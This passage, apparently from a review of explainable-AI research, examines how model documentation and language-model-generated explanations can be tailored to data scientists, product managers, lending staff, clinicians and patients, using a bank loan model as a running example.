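3. Draft a template, which is a list of questions.
4. Try to fill it in.
5. Have the real suppliers fill it in.
6. Ask readers in each role what is missing, superfluous or confusing.
7. Make further templates for other audiences.

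Richards and colleagues used the method for nearly two dozen models and found that suppliers have trouble imagining what readers need to know, and that readers may not know themselves until someone questions them. One of their examples is a model that finds objects in photographs. A developer choosing a model from a catalog gets a template of ten questions about its inputs, performance and weaknesses. If a city wanted to use the model to find damaged property in photographs that residents send in, its ethics board would need a different template, with more about personal data and possible bias and only a brief entry on the type of model.

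### A three-month test of FactSheets

In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, three of the method's creators, followed a healthcare AI organization for three months while it used the method to document four models. They interviewed six people who wrote the FactSheets, one of them twice, and ten readers. The readers judged the two finished FactSheets. One covered models that help health-insurance fraud investigators find relevant passages in policies, and the other covered a model that predicts the risk of death for a hospital stay.

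The writers had no training in user-centered design, but they could follow the method. One tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers and filling in a template based on a published example. The team then had to rewrite much of the result.

Readers rated the FactSheets highly on all seven quality measures, including completeness and vocabulary. Nine of the ten readers thought they were better than earlier documents, and the tenth already knew the existing documents for her model well. When a reader gave less than the top rating, the interviewer asked what was missing.

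| Reader | Missing information |
|---|---|
| Product manager | More on how the model differs from competitors' products, existing deployments and customers, prices, maturity, sales materials |
| Regulatory specialist | More on the difference from competitors, costs and benefits of deployment, known risks and remedies, how to interpret the performance figures |
| Business analyst | What counts as a good or bad performance figure |
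| Data scientist | Existing deployments, ways to improve the model, customer feedback, past evaluations |
| Domain expert, consultant, database administrator | Nothing |

Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that detailed needs are unlikely to overlap between roles, but their own list contains some overlap. The product manager and the data scientist both wanted to know where the model was already in use, and three readers wanted more information about how it differed from competitors' products. Two readers who both dealt with customers, on the other hand, asked for different things. With only one or two people in each role, we can't tell whether a product manager's request reflects the role or the person. Still, three people with quite different jobs were satisfied with the same document as their colleagues.

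Each writer spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet. The first took two people 39 hours in total, and later ones reused its template. Writers complained most often about arranging meetings with readers, and some also spent a lot of time searching through scattered documents. The researchers were evaluating their own method, and they did not measure whether readers made better decisions. The study also ended too early to show whether the team would keep the FactSheets up to date.

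### Progressive disclosure

A layered document could serve both the readers who wanted more detail and the three who wanted none. This design technique, called progressive disclosure, shows an overview first and details on request. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest a top level that nearly everyone can use, with specialized levels underneath, as a product comparison might give a refrigerator's energy rating first and its technical data on another page.

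Their interviews offer some support for this. Seven of the ten readers found the FactSheet a good starting point for learning about the parts of the model relevant to their work. One writer liked that people could follow links for details the FactSheet lacked. The regulatory specialist expected it to replace three preliminary meetings of five or six people, partly because it identified whom to contact.

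Many people will read only the top layer. The nurses in the ventilator project doubted that they would open the second. A warning that every reader must see, such as the error rate for seasonal workers, therefore belongs in the top layer, even if it makes the overview longer.

### Organizing a record by question

A company could also arrange its record by question instead of by role, using the "question bank" in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). The bank lists questions users might ask about an AI system and draws on interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners. The table gives its main kinds of question, with examples for the loan model.

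| Kind of question | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which borrowers did the model learn from? | Description of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.40 mean? | Statement of intended use |
| Performance | How often is it wrong about seasonal workers? | Test results by group |
| How | What does it rely on in general? | Global explanation |
| Why | Why did this applicant score 0.40? | Feature attribution |
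| Why not | Why was the score not below the cut-off? | Comparison with an approved applicant |
| What if | What would the score be with less debt? | Another run of the model |
| How to be that | What change would lead to approval? | Counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How much more could an approved applicant borrow elsewhere and still qualify? | Range within which the decision stays the same |

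When readers pick their own questions, the company does not have to guess what a product manager wants. A product manager who used to build models can open the attributions, and a data scientist about to meet the client can open the statement of intended use. But a head of lending who has never thought about the age of the training data will not look it up, so the company still needs to choose a few entries to show each role.

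### One loan decision, three views

IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360 matches explanation methods to roles. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the toolkit's eight methods and a decision tree for choosing between them. The choice depends partly on whether the person wants to understand the data or the model, and whether they want to understand one prediction or the model as a whole.

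A web demonstration applies the idea to real data on home-equity credit, with views for a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer. The data scientist gets a global explanation in the form of a readable model that combines simple rules, and the customer gets a contrastive explanation, which is similar to a counterfactual. In the paper's lending scenario, a loan officer who wants to check a recommendation would use a method that finds similar past applicants, and a bank executive would receive a simpler model that imitates the original.

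Arya and colleagues proposed these matches based on what each person would plausibly want to do. They did not test whether loan officers check recommendations better when shown similar applicants than when shown a counterfactual, or whether the data scientist's view would have served the executive just as well.

Two years later, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reported how organizations had used the toolkit. A data science team at a large financial institution wanted to answer four questions about each model: which features mattered most overall, which had driven a particular decision, what small change would alter it, and whether similar inputs led to the same decision. Answering all four took several methods, since a global explanation alone would have answered only the first. The toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so they are not independent evidence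 of what data scientists need.

In an example from the same report, engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer asked for a decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. The researchers used an accurate neural network to improve a small tree, which pointed to factors including certain pressures and acid concentrations. An engineer began controlling some of these factors more tightly, and the share of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

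### Who, what and how

The three questions in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (who, what and how) lead to more detailed decisions. "What" involves four choices: whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to show how inputs relate to outputs or how the model works internally, whether to use a method that needs access to the model's internals, and how much computing to use. "How" is the choice of format, which can be numbers, pictures, text or something interactive.

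The paper then matches methods and formats to its four groups (developers, operators, validators and people affected by decisions), but the matches vary. Its table of formats assigns interactive explanations to operators and affected people, but according to the text, they appeal most to developers, validators and skilled operators. The table of methods lists SHAP under developers and validators. Yet in the worked example, where an imagined hospital wants to predict which heart patients will need readmission, the explanation chosen for a doctor is a bar chart of SHAP values.

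The paper presents its tables as starting points, and their inconsistencies are a good reason to treat them that way. The doctor's case differs from the table because the designer considered the task, the hospital's budget and the charts that doctors already read. The example also shows a drawback of asking "who" first, which is that the patient may get no explanation once the designer has chosen the doctor.

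### A record that must agree with the model

The toolkit computes each explanation separately, so two people who ask about the same model can receive conflicting accounts. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a single record of a model's behavior that grows as the model is used and supplies every explanation. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to fit everything observed but need not be true about what nobody can observe. They likewise require the record to fit the model's known behavior, but do not claim that it reveals the model's "true reasoning".

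The record has five parts:

- the observations, which are inputs the model has received and the outputs it gave, plus any extra measurements
- a type of readable model, such as a set of rules
- procedures for building the readable model and for correcting it
- the current readable model, which must agree with the original on every observation in the record
- documentation detailed enough for an outsider to check and maintain the whole

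People get explanations through "interfaces", small programs that take a question, look up the answer in the record and present it in a suitable form. Anyone can add an interface later. If a new case contradicts the readable model, the maintenance procedure corrects the model, so the next person to ask gets an answer consistent with that case.

The worked example uses a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. For each animal, LIME identifies up to three measurements that most affected the network's classification. The software then places the animal in a "box", which is defined by a range for each of those measurements and a class. In the loan example, a box might contain applicants with debts between $20,000 and $30,000 and incomes between $25,000 and $35,000, all of whom the model refused.

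After 4,177 animals, 20 boxes reproduced every classification in the record. Only 187 animals, or 4.5%, had required a correction or addition. Three interfaces address the kinds of questions in the question bank. The first shows the rule that applies to an animal, the second also shows the nearest box with a different class, and the third maps which measurements matter where.

The guarantee covers only cases already in the record. If an applicant reduced her debt enough to move into a box where the model had approved everyone on record, it might still refuse her. The bank should therefore run the model on her new figures before telling her what to change. Looking up a new case also requires running both the original model and LIME, whose results can vary between runs.

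The record also reproduces the model's mistakes. The neural network classified only 64% of animals correctly when its developers checked it. Müller and colleagues offer a proof of concept and report no user tests. They also assume that the model never changes. After retraining the model, the company would have to start a new record, although it could run the new model on the old inputs. They leave open who may read or alter the record and how to protect the personal data in it.

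### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. As with recruitment software, the software company has a duty to explain to the bank, and the bank to the applicant. Article 13 requires the company (the "provider") to give the bank (the "deployer") clear instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight arrangements and necessary maintenance. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups, its training data, and information that helps the bank interpret an output. A good Model Card would already contain much of this.

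Article 86 allows an applicant to ask for an explanation if the bank bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Feature attributions alone would not explain the system's role, since they don't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it.

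The Act assigns these duties to companies and does not specify what the product manager or the head of lending should see. But the software company has to supply facts that perhaps only its data scientist knows, and the bank has to be able to use them. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

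### One record for the loan model

For the loan model, a single record could combine a FactSheet, stored predictions and business figures. Every entry would include the version number of the model it describes.

| Entry | Who supplies it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, approved uses and cut-off | Head of lending | When lending policy changes |
| Training data, with sources, dates and gaps | Data scientist | At each retraining |
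| Test results, overall and by group | Data scientist, with checks by the model validator | At each retraining |
| Each applicant's inputs, score and decision, and whether a loan officer overruled the model | The bank's software | With each application |
| Repayments and defaults | Bank staff who monitor the model | Monthly |
| Profit on a repaid loan and loss on a default | The bank's finance staff | Quarterly |

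The software keeps every version of the model, so it can calculate attributions and counterfactuals on request. Each role has a page for the decision it faces at that stage.

| Role | Page during the trial | Page after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Misjudged test applicants, with attributions and the option to change inputs and rerun the model | Predicted and actual defaults by month, changes in applicants since training, decisions that loan officers overruled |
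| Product manager | Error rates with sample sizes, gaps in the training data, uses the model does not suit | Promises made to the bank that the latest results no longer support, changes in the newest version |
| Head of lending | Approvals, expected defaults and expected profit at each possible cut-off | Actual defaults and profit at the current cut-off, with a warning when defaults exceed the estimate |

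All three pages would start with the same short summary of what the model is for and where it is weak. Anyone could open another role's page unless it contained something confidential, because the roles are only a guess about what each person wants first. For a disputed refusal, everyone would open the same case page, which would show the applicant's attributions, the smallest change that would lead to approval and a note of what the loan officer did.

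In the earlier example, the bank earned $1,000 on a repaid loan and lost $3,000 on a default, which gave a best cut-off of 0.25. Suppose the bank has approved 200 applicants with an estimated risk of 0.20. It expected 40 to default and 160 to repay, for a profit of $40,000. A year later, 56 have defaulted and 144 have repaid, so the bank has lost $24,000.

One entry in the record leads three people to act differently. The data scientist's page shows that 28% of this group defaulted rather than the estimated 20%, a gap that chance would rarely produce, so she begins to look for the cause. The product manager sees that the company can no longer stand by the accuracy figure it gave the bank. The head of lending sees the loss. If actual risk is 1.4 times the estimate for everyone, as it was for this group, the bank now breaks even at an estimated risk of about 0.18, and the head of lending can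 lower the cut-off while the data scientist works on a new model.

Nobody has tested this design. The company could find out whether the separate pages are worth building by giving some staff the whole record and others only their own page, then comparing how quickly and how well each group responds to the same change in defaults.

### Upkeep, confidentiality and versions

The hours spent on the first FactSheets are probably a small part of the total work, because somebody has to revise each one after every retraining or change of staff. Software can log scores and repayments, but a person has to write down the model's purpose and judge whether a gap in the data matters. Richards and colleagues say a FactSheet may run to a hundred pages or more in some regulated industries.

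The record for the loan model would also contain two companies' secrets. The bank may not want its supplier to know what it earns on a loan, and the software company may not want the bank to see how it built the features. Each company would probably store its own entries and share only some of them, with the two sets linked by version number. But hiding an entry can affect other people's work. If the product manager can't see the bank's losses, she may treat an increase in defaults as a minor change in accuracy.

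Separate pages can also become inconsistent. Before the healthcare organization adopted FactSheets, its staff sometimes had several documents that contradicted one another. A single source helped, and one consultant was pleased that she could copy an approved paragraph into a client's document. But a copied paragraph doesn't change when the FactSheet does, so the client may be reading outdated text. Pages that the software generates from the record avoid this problem as long as people read the live page rather than a saved copy.

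Old versions have to remain available too. If the bank refuses an applicant in March, retrains the model in May and receives a request for an explanation in June, it has to explain the March decision. The current model might decide differently, or reach the same decision for different reasons. The bank can give a correct explanation only if it has kept the model, applicant data and cut-off it used in March.

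## Software that rewrites one explanation for each audience

A large language model can write the text for each role's page of a shared record in seconds. Given a loan applicant's SHAP values, it can produce a technical note for the data scientist and a few plain sentences for the head of lending. Both readers then rely on the same evidence, as long as the rewriting has not changed it.

### From attributions to sentences

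*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two parts, both using the language model GPT-4o. The Narrator takes a list of features with their values and SHAP values and turns it into prose. In one example, a house has 2,090 square feet of living space, with a SHAP value of 16,382.07, and the Narrator writes that the space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. Users supply a few sample texts in the style they want, so a company could write one set for data scientists and another for business owners. The Grader then scores each text, and the software can show the original chart in place of a poor one.

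Samples improved the style but made the texts less accurate. Without samples, the Narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for style and 0.9 for brevity. With five handwritten samples, style rose to 3.6 and brevity to 3.7, while accuracy fell to 3.1. The best compromise was one handwritten sample and three that the software had generated and checked, which kept accuracy at 3.8.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from grading errors. The Grader agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 test texts, but it marked every text in one dataset as inaccurate, even with the best-performing samples. Those texts described files as "larger", and the Grader had no information about typical file sizes. Zytek and colleagues did not test the texts on users.

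### XstrAI: one card, three texts

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke risk to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It plans and checks each explanation according to who will read it.

It starts from an ExplanationCard, a file that holds one person's data, the model's prediction, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature and limits on what a text may claim. All three readers' texts come from the same card, and no later step can alter it. For each reader, three language-model agents then work in turn:

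1. The Framer plans the text, including the order of the features, the tone and any necessary cautions.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the card and the plan.
3. The Reviewer compares the text with the card and either accepts it or returns it to the Framer, the Narrator or both. It can ask for at most two revisions.

The Reviewer checks that the text adds nothing that is not in the card, keeps the direction and relative size of the SHAP values, and describes the model's behavior rather than the causes of a disease. It also checks that the text gives no treatment or lifestyle advice and suits its reader. In one stroke case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the model's estimate. The Reviewer sent the draft back to the Narrator with instructions to separate the features that raised the estimate from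 those that lowered it.

Musicco and colleagues compared 14 systems on 208 cases. They tested three versions of XstrAI, their own version of Explingo, and ten simpler setups. In the simplest, a language model received the card and wrote one generic text. Others used a single prompt that also named the reader's role.

### What the judges preferred

Three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) acted as judges. For each case and each kind of reader, they ranked the 14 texts from best to worst. Musicco and colleagues converted the rankings into scores, with zero as the average. The probability that a system with score s beats the average system is

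1 / (1 + e^(−s))

so a score of +1 means winning about 73% of the time.

XstrAI's text for patients scored +6.27 when the judges ranked texts for patients, so it would almost always beat the average system. The same text scored −4.88 when they ranked texts for data scientists, so it would beat the average system less than 1% of the time. The generic texts mostly stayed near the average for every reader. By the judges' standards, a text tailored to the wrong reader is worse than a generic one. A company that chooses texts by job title risks this mismatch, because a product manager who used to build models might receive a text meant for someone else.

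The extra agents did not always help. For data scientists, a single prompt that named the role scored +6.07 with one language model and +4.56 with another, while XstrAI came third. Musicco and colleagues suggest that data scientists want all the values, ranks and directions, which one detailed prompt can provide.

For clinicians, XstrAI came first with +2.60. A generic text came second, ahead of both texts written from a prompt naming the clinician's role. But agreement between the judges was low for clinicians, at 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual minimum for reliable ratings.

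Fifteen people also rated XstrAI's texts: five medical specialists, five data professionals, and five lay readers standing in for patients. Each rated six texts written for their own group. The specialists gave the highest ratings, with 4.7 out of 5 for understanding and 4.1 for trust, although the two models they read about were right only 68% and 77% of the time. The lay readers gave 4.2 for understanding but a neutral 3.0 for trust. Nobody rated another group's text or a text from another system, so these ratings cannot show that the tailoring helped.

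### What the patient text lost

Musicco and colleagues also measured how well each text matched its card. A language model extracted from each text the feature values, the direction of each effect and the order of the features, and software compared them with the card. A score of 1 means full agreement.

| Text | Values | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, data scientist | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
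| XstrAI, clinician | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, patient (Qwen) | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |
| Single prompt, patient (Gemma) | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.891 |

The zero for values is deliberate, because XstrAI leaves raw numbers out of patient texts. The 0.698 for directions is more worrying. XstrAI's Narrator uses the same Qwen model as one of the single-prompt systems, which kept 99% of the directions, so the loss probably comes from XstrAI's planning and review rather than from the model's ability to write plainly and accurately.

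Some of the lost directions may be wrong, and others may be too vague for the extracting model to identify. "Your debt and your income both played a part" contains no error, but an applicant could not tell from it which of the two had counted against them. The judges still ranked XstrAI's text for patients above the more faithful single-prompt texts, so a high rank from them does not guarantee faithfulness.

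### When a new order helps and when it misleads

XstrAI also changed the order of the features in its patient texts, by design. Features that a patient might change, such as body mass index, moved up by 0.62 places on average, and others, such as age, moved down by 0.31. In the texts for clinicians and data scientists, the order hardly changed.

Suppose a refused loan applicant's SHAP values are 0.10 for a short credit history, 0.06 for debt and 0.04 for income. A letter that begins with debt helps an applicant who wants to know what to work on, because nobody can lengthen a credit history quickly. But a model validator reading the same letter could conclude that the model relies mainly on debt. The letter could avoid this by stating that credit history counted most and that debt counted most among the things the applicant can change.

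The applicant might also assume that paying off the debt will lead to approval, which SHAP values cannot show. In medicine, the new order can even conflict with the Reviewer's rules, which forbid lifestyle advice. A reader may take a text that opens with body mass index as advice to lose weight, although the SHAP value shows only how the model used the number.

The right order also depends on what each reader can change, which is the question of business actionability that TechCorp's clients raised. If the software puts debt first for the applicant, there is no reason to do the same for the head of lending, who can change the approval cut-off but not the applicant's debt.

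### Plausible falsehoods

Language models can also get the direction of a feature's effect wrong because the true direction sounds odd. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for people a prediction model had rejected. The 400 cases came from four datasets covering credit, employment and education, and each prompt included the three features with the largest SHAP values.

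To find errors, they used a method similar to the one for XstrAI, which Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) described in *How good is my story?*. A separate language model extracts the claims from each text, and software checks them. In a manual check of 100 texts, the extraction was completely correct for 94.

| Language model | Correct directions, credit data | Correct directions, all four datasets |
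|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

Small differences add up when a text covers several features. If errors were independent, a text about three features would have all three directions right about 96% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% with GPT-4o mini.

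In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favor, as did a credit history labeled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. An applicant would probably believe the false version because it makes more sense than the true one. A data scientist needs the true version because the odd effect of a "critical" credit history may come from badly labeled training data, and rewriting the explanation can hide that clue.

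Some errors arose because the prompt contained no reason for the decision. The education model assigned students to remedial classes if their estimated risk of failing was above 10%. In a third of those cases, all three top features had lowered the risk, but not enough. When asked to explain the decision, two of the language models described these favorable features as unfavorable, and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

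These errors affected women more than men. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, and the direction of the most important feature was right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding gender from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on experience.

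More faithful models had a different problem. In the law-school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with the statement covered fewer of the applicant's other features. A bank that sent such letters would have to check both the model and the letters for bias, and its model validator would have to approve a second system.

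### Automatic checks and adjustable styles

Software can look for such errors before anyone reads the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) use one agent to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft and compare them with the SHAP table. Another agent looks up the correct entries and sends the writing agent instructions for fixing the errors.

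Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, combine checks of this kind with a style that each reader can adjust. The style consists of four settings between 0 and 1: how technical the text is, how long it is, how deeply it analyzes the prediction, and how much it says about what to do next. The settings start from a typical profile, such as that of a bank officer or a loan applicant. After reading a text, the person comments in ordinary language, and a language model converts the comment into a change between −1 and 1 for each setting. The software then calculates

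new setting = old setting + 0.2 × change

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a head of lending whose settings were all 0.5 asked for much less jargon and many more suggestions, the technical setting would fall to 0.3 and the setting for suggestions would rise to 0.7. Two product managers with the same title could therefore end up with different texts.

Each draft has to pass three checks. First, ordinary code compares the numbers in the draft with those in the original explanation. Second, the draft must mention every feature that the counterfactual changes. Third, a language model checks whether the style matches the settings. If a draft fails, the software requests another, up to ten times.

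Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on diabetes and loan-default predictions with two language models. PONTE's checks raised the share of texts with the right numbers from 96–99% to 100%. Completeness and style improved more. In the most extreme case, the share of texts in the requested style rose from 39% to 94%. Successful runs needed fewer than two rounds on average. But the scores came from PONTE's own checks, so they show that the software can meet its own requirements, but not whether readers understood more.

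The number check also allows a margin of 0.05. If the margin is absolute, a letter to the refused applicant could report the SHAP value for debt as 0.02 instead of 0.06 and still pass.

### Letting readers ask their own questions

A company could also let people ask for the explanation they want. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) use a language model only to translate the question into commands. If someone asked how lower glucose would affect the predictions for men over twenty, the commands would select those men, reduce their glucose values and run the prediction model again. The software then inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.

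This design avoids plausible falsehoods because the language model never writes about the results. The model can still turn a question into the wrong commands, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question. The best language model in the 2022 tests produced exactly the right commands for 64% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset, and current models would probably do much better. The prewritten answers restate the group and the change, so the user has a chance to notice the mistake.

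Besides attributions, TalkToModel can report a model's accuracy and the kinds of cases it gets wrong, so a product manager could use it to ask about error rates. It covers 30 of the 31 questions that Slack and colleagues took from Liao and colleagues' question bank. It also chooses between versions of LIME and SHAP by testing which version's top features affect the prediction most. Users avoid a technical decision but don't see any disagreement between the methods.

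Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular dashboard. Counting unanswered questions as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got about 94% right with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

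These results are some of the best evidence that a single mechanism can serve people with very different knowledge, because they measure correct answers rather than opinions. The groups differed more in what they liked than in how well they answered. In the healthcare group, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group, one of whom preferred to look at the data directly.

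The researchers supplied the questions, however, so the test shows that people could find answers, not that they would know what to ask.

### What model judges and simulated readers can show

Much of this research uses language models in place of readers because the models are cheap and can rate thousands of texts. *XAI-Arena* tested this practice on a large scale by having GPT-5.4 rate explanations while playing a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The researchers then calculated ω² (omega squared), which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that the role accounts for.

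| Quality rated | Share due to simulated role (ω²) |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.711 |
| Overall interpretability | 0.630 |
| Clarity | 0.596 |
| Actionability | 0.467 |
| Faithfulness | 0.071 |
| Transparency | 0.037 |

The pattern is plausible, because how simple a chart seems depends on the reader, while its faithfulness to the model does not. But the instructions produced some of the pattern by describing the simulated end user as someone with no technical background who wants a clear, simple explanation, so low ratings for simplicity were to be expected. The figures therefore show how strongly GPT-5.4 associates roles with preferences, not how much real readers differ.

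The faithfulness ratings are also doubtful. They barely correlated (−0.127, where 1 would be perfect agreement) with a test much like BMW's, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how much the model's output changes. The judge knew which method had produced each explanation and rated SHAP 2.23 points above LIME on a seven-point scale, so it may have been rating the methods' reputations.

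Ratings from 48 people agreed fairly well with the judge's overall, with a correlation of 0.693. But for actionability the correlation was −0.894, so explanations that people found more useful for deciding what to do tended to get lower ratings from the judge. That figure comes from only four explanations and could be due to chance, but actionability is the quality business owners asked about most directly. The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. For interpretability, ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well (0.673), while those from Claude and Mistral Small 4 had almost no correlation (−0.015).

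In the XstrAI study, all three judges matched every text to its intended reader. This shows that the texts differ in recognizable ways, but not that they suit those readers. A text can sound like a patient leaflet and still misinform patients. Model judges are more useful for narrow checks with a known answer, such as whether a text has reversed the direction of a SHAP value, and for choosing which drafts to test on people.

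Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave simulated readers tasks instead of asking for their opinions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for non-experts and judged predictions of a household's energy use, with and without a well-written explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. When the readers estimated the size of a prediction's error, they were right 41.7% of the time with only the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% with the explanation added. The explanation also seemed to make them less likely to notice that predictions for unusual inputs were unreliable.

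A language model can read a table of SHAP values without help, so it may gain less from prose than a head of lending would. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people saw charts with and without text from a language model. With the text, they rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher, both on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. Neither study tested whether people made better decisions.

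### The missing business readers

None of the studies reviewed here tested rewritten explanations on product managers or business owners. XstrAI's readers were clinicians, data scientists and lay people. For PONTE, 17 people rated texts while playing roles such as bank officer. The four with a background in economics or finance were less satisfied than the nine computer scientists, particularly with how well the texts explained what would lead to a different outcome. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to let technical staff judge texts on behalf of business readers.

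*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest to the bank's situation. Three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, chose between expert notes that a language model wrote before and after additional training. Prospective applicants made the same choice between consumer messages. The professionals did not judge the consumer messages, so the comparison cannot show whether one text would have served both groups. Unlike XstrAI, the paper's system uses its language model to make the loan decision as well as explain it, and the expert and consumer prompts lead to separate decisions. A bank would therefore have to make sure that the loan officer and the applicant were reading about the same decision.

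To adapt XstrAI for a product manager and a head of lending, the software company would first have to add test results and the cost of a default to the card, then write new instructions for each role. SHAP values contain neither figure, and a language model that invents reasons for a refusal might invent these figures too. The company could then give every text to people in all three roles and score their decisions to find out whether the product manager needs a separate text or could use the data scientist's.
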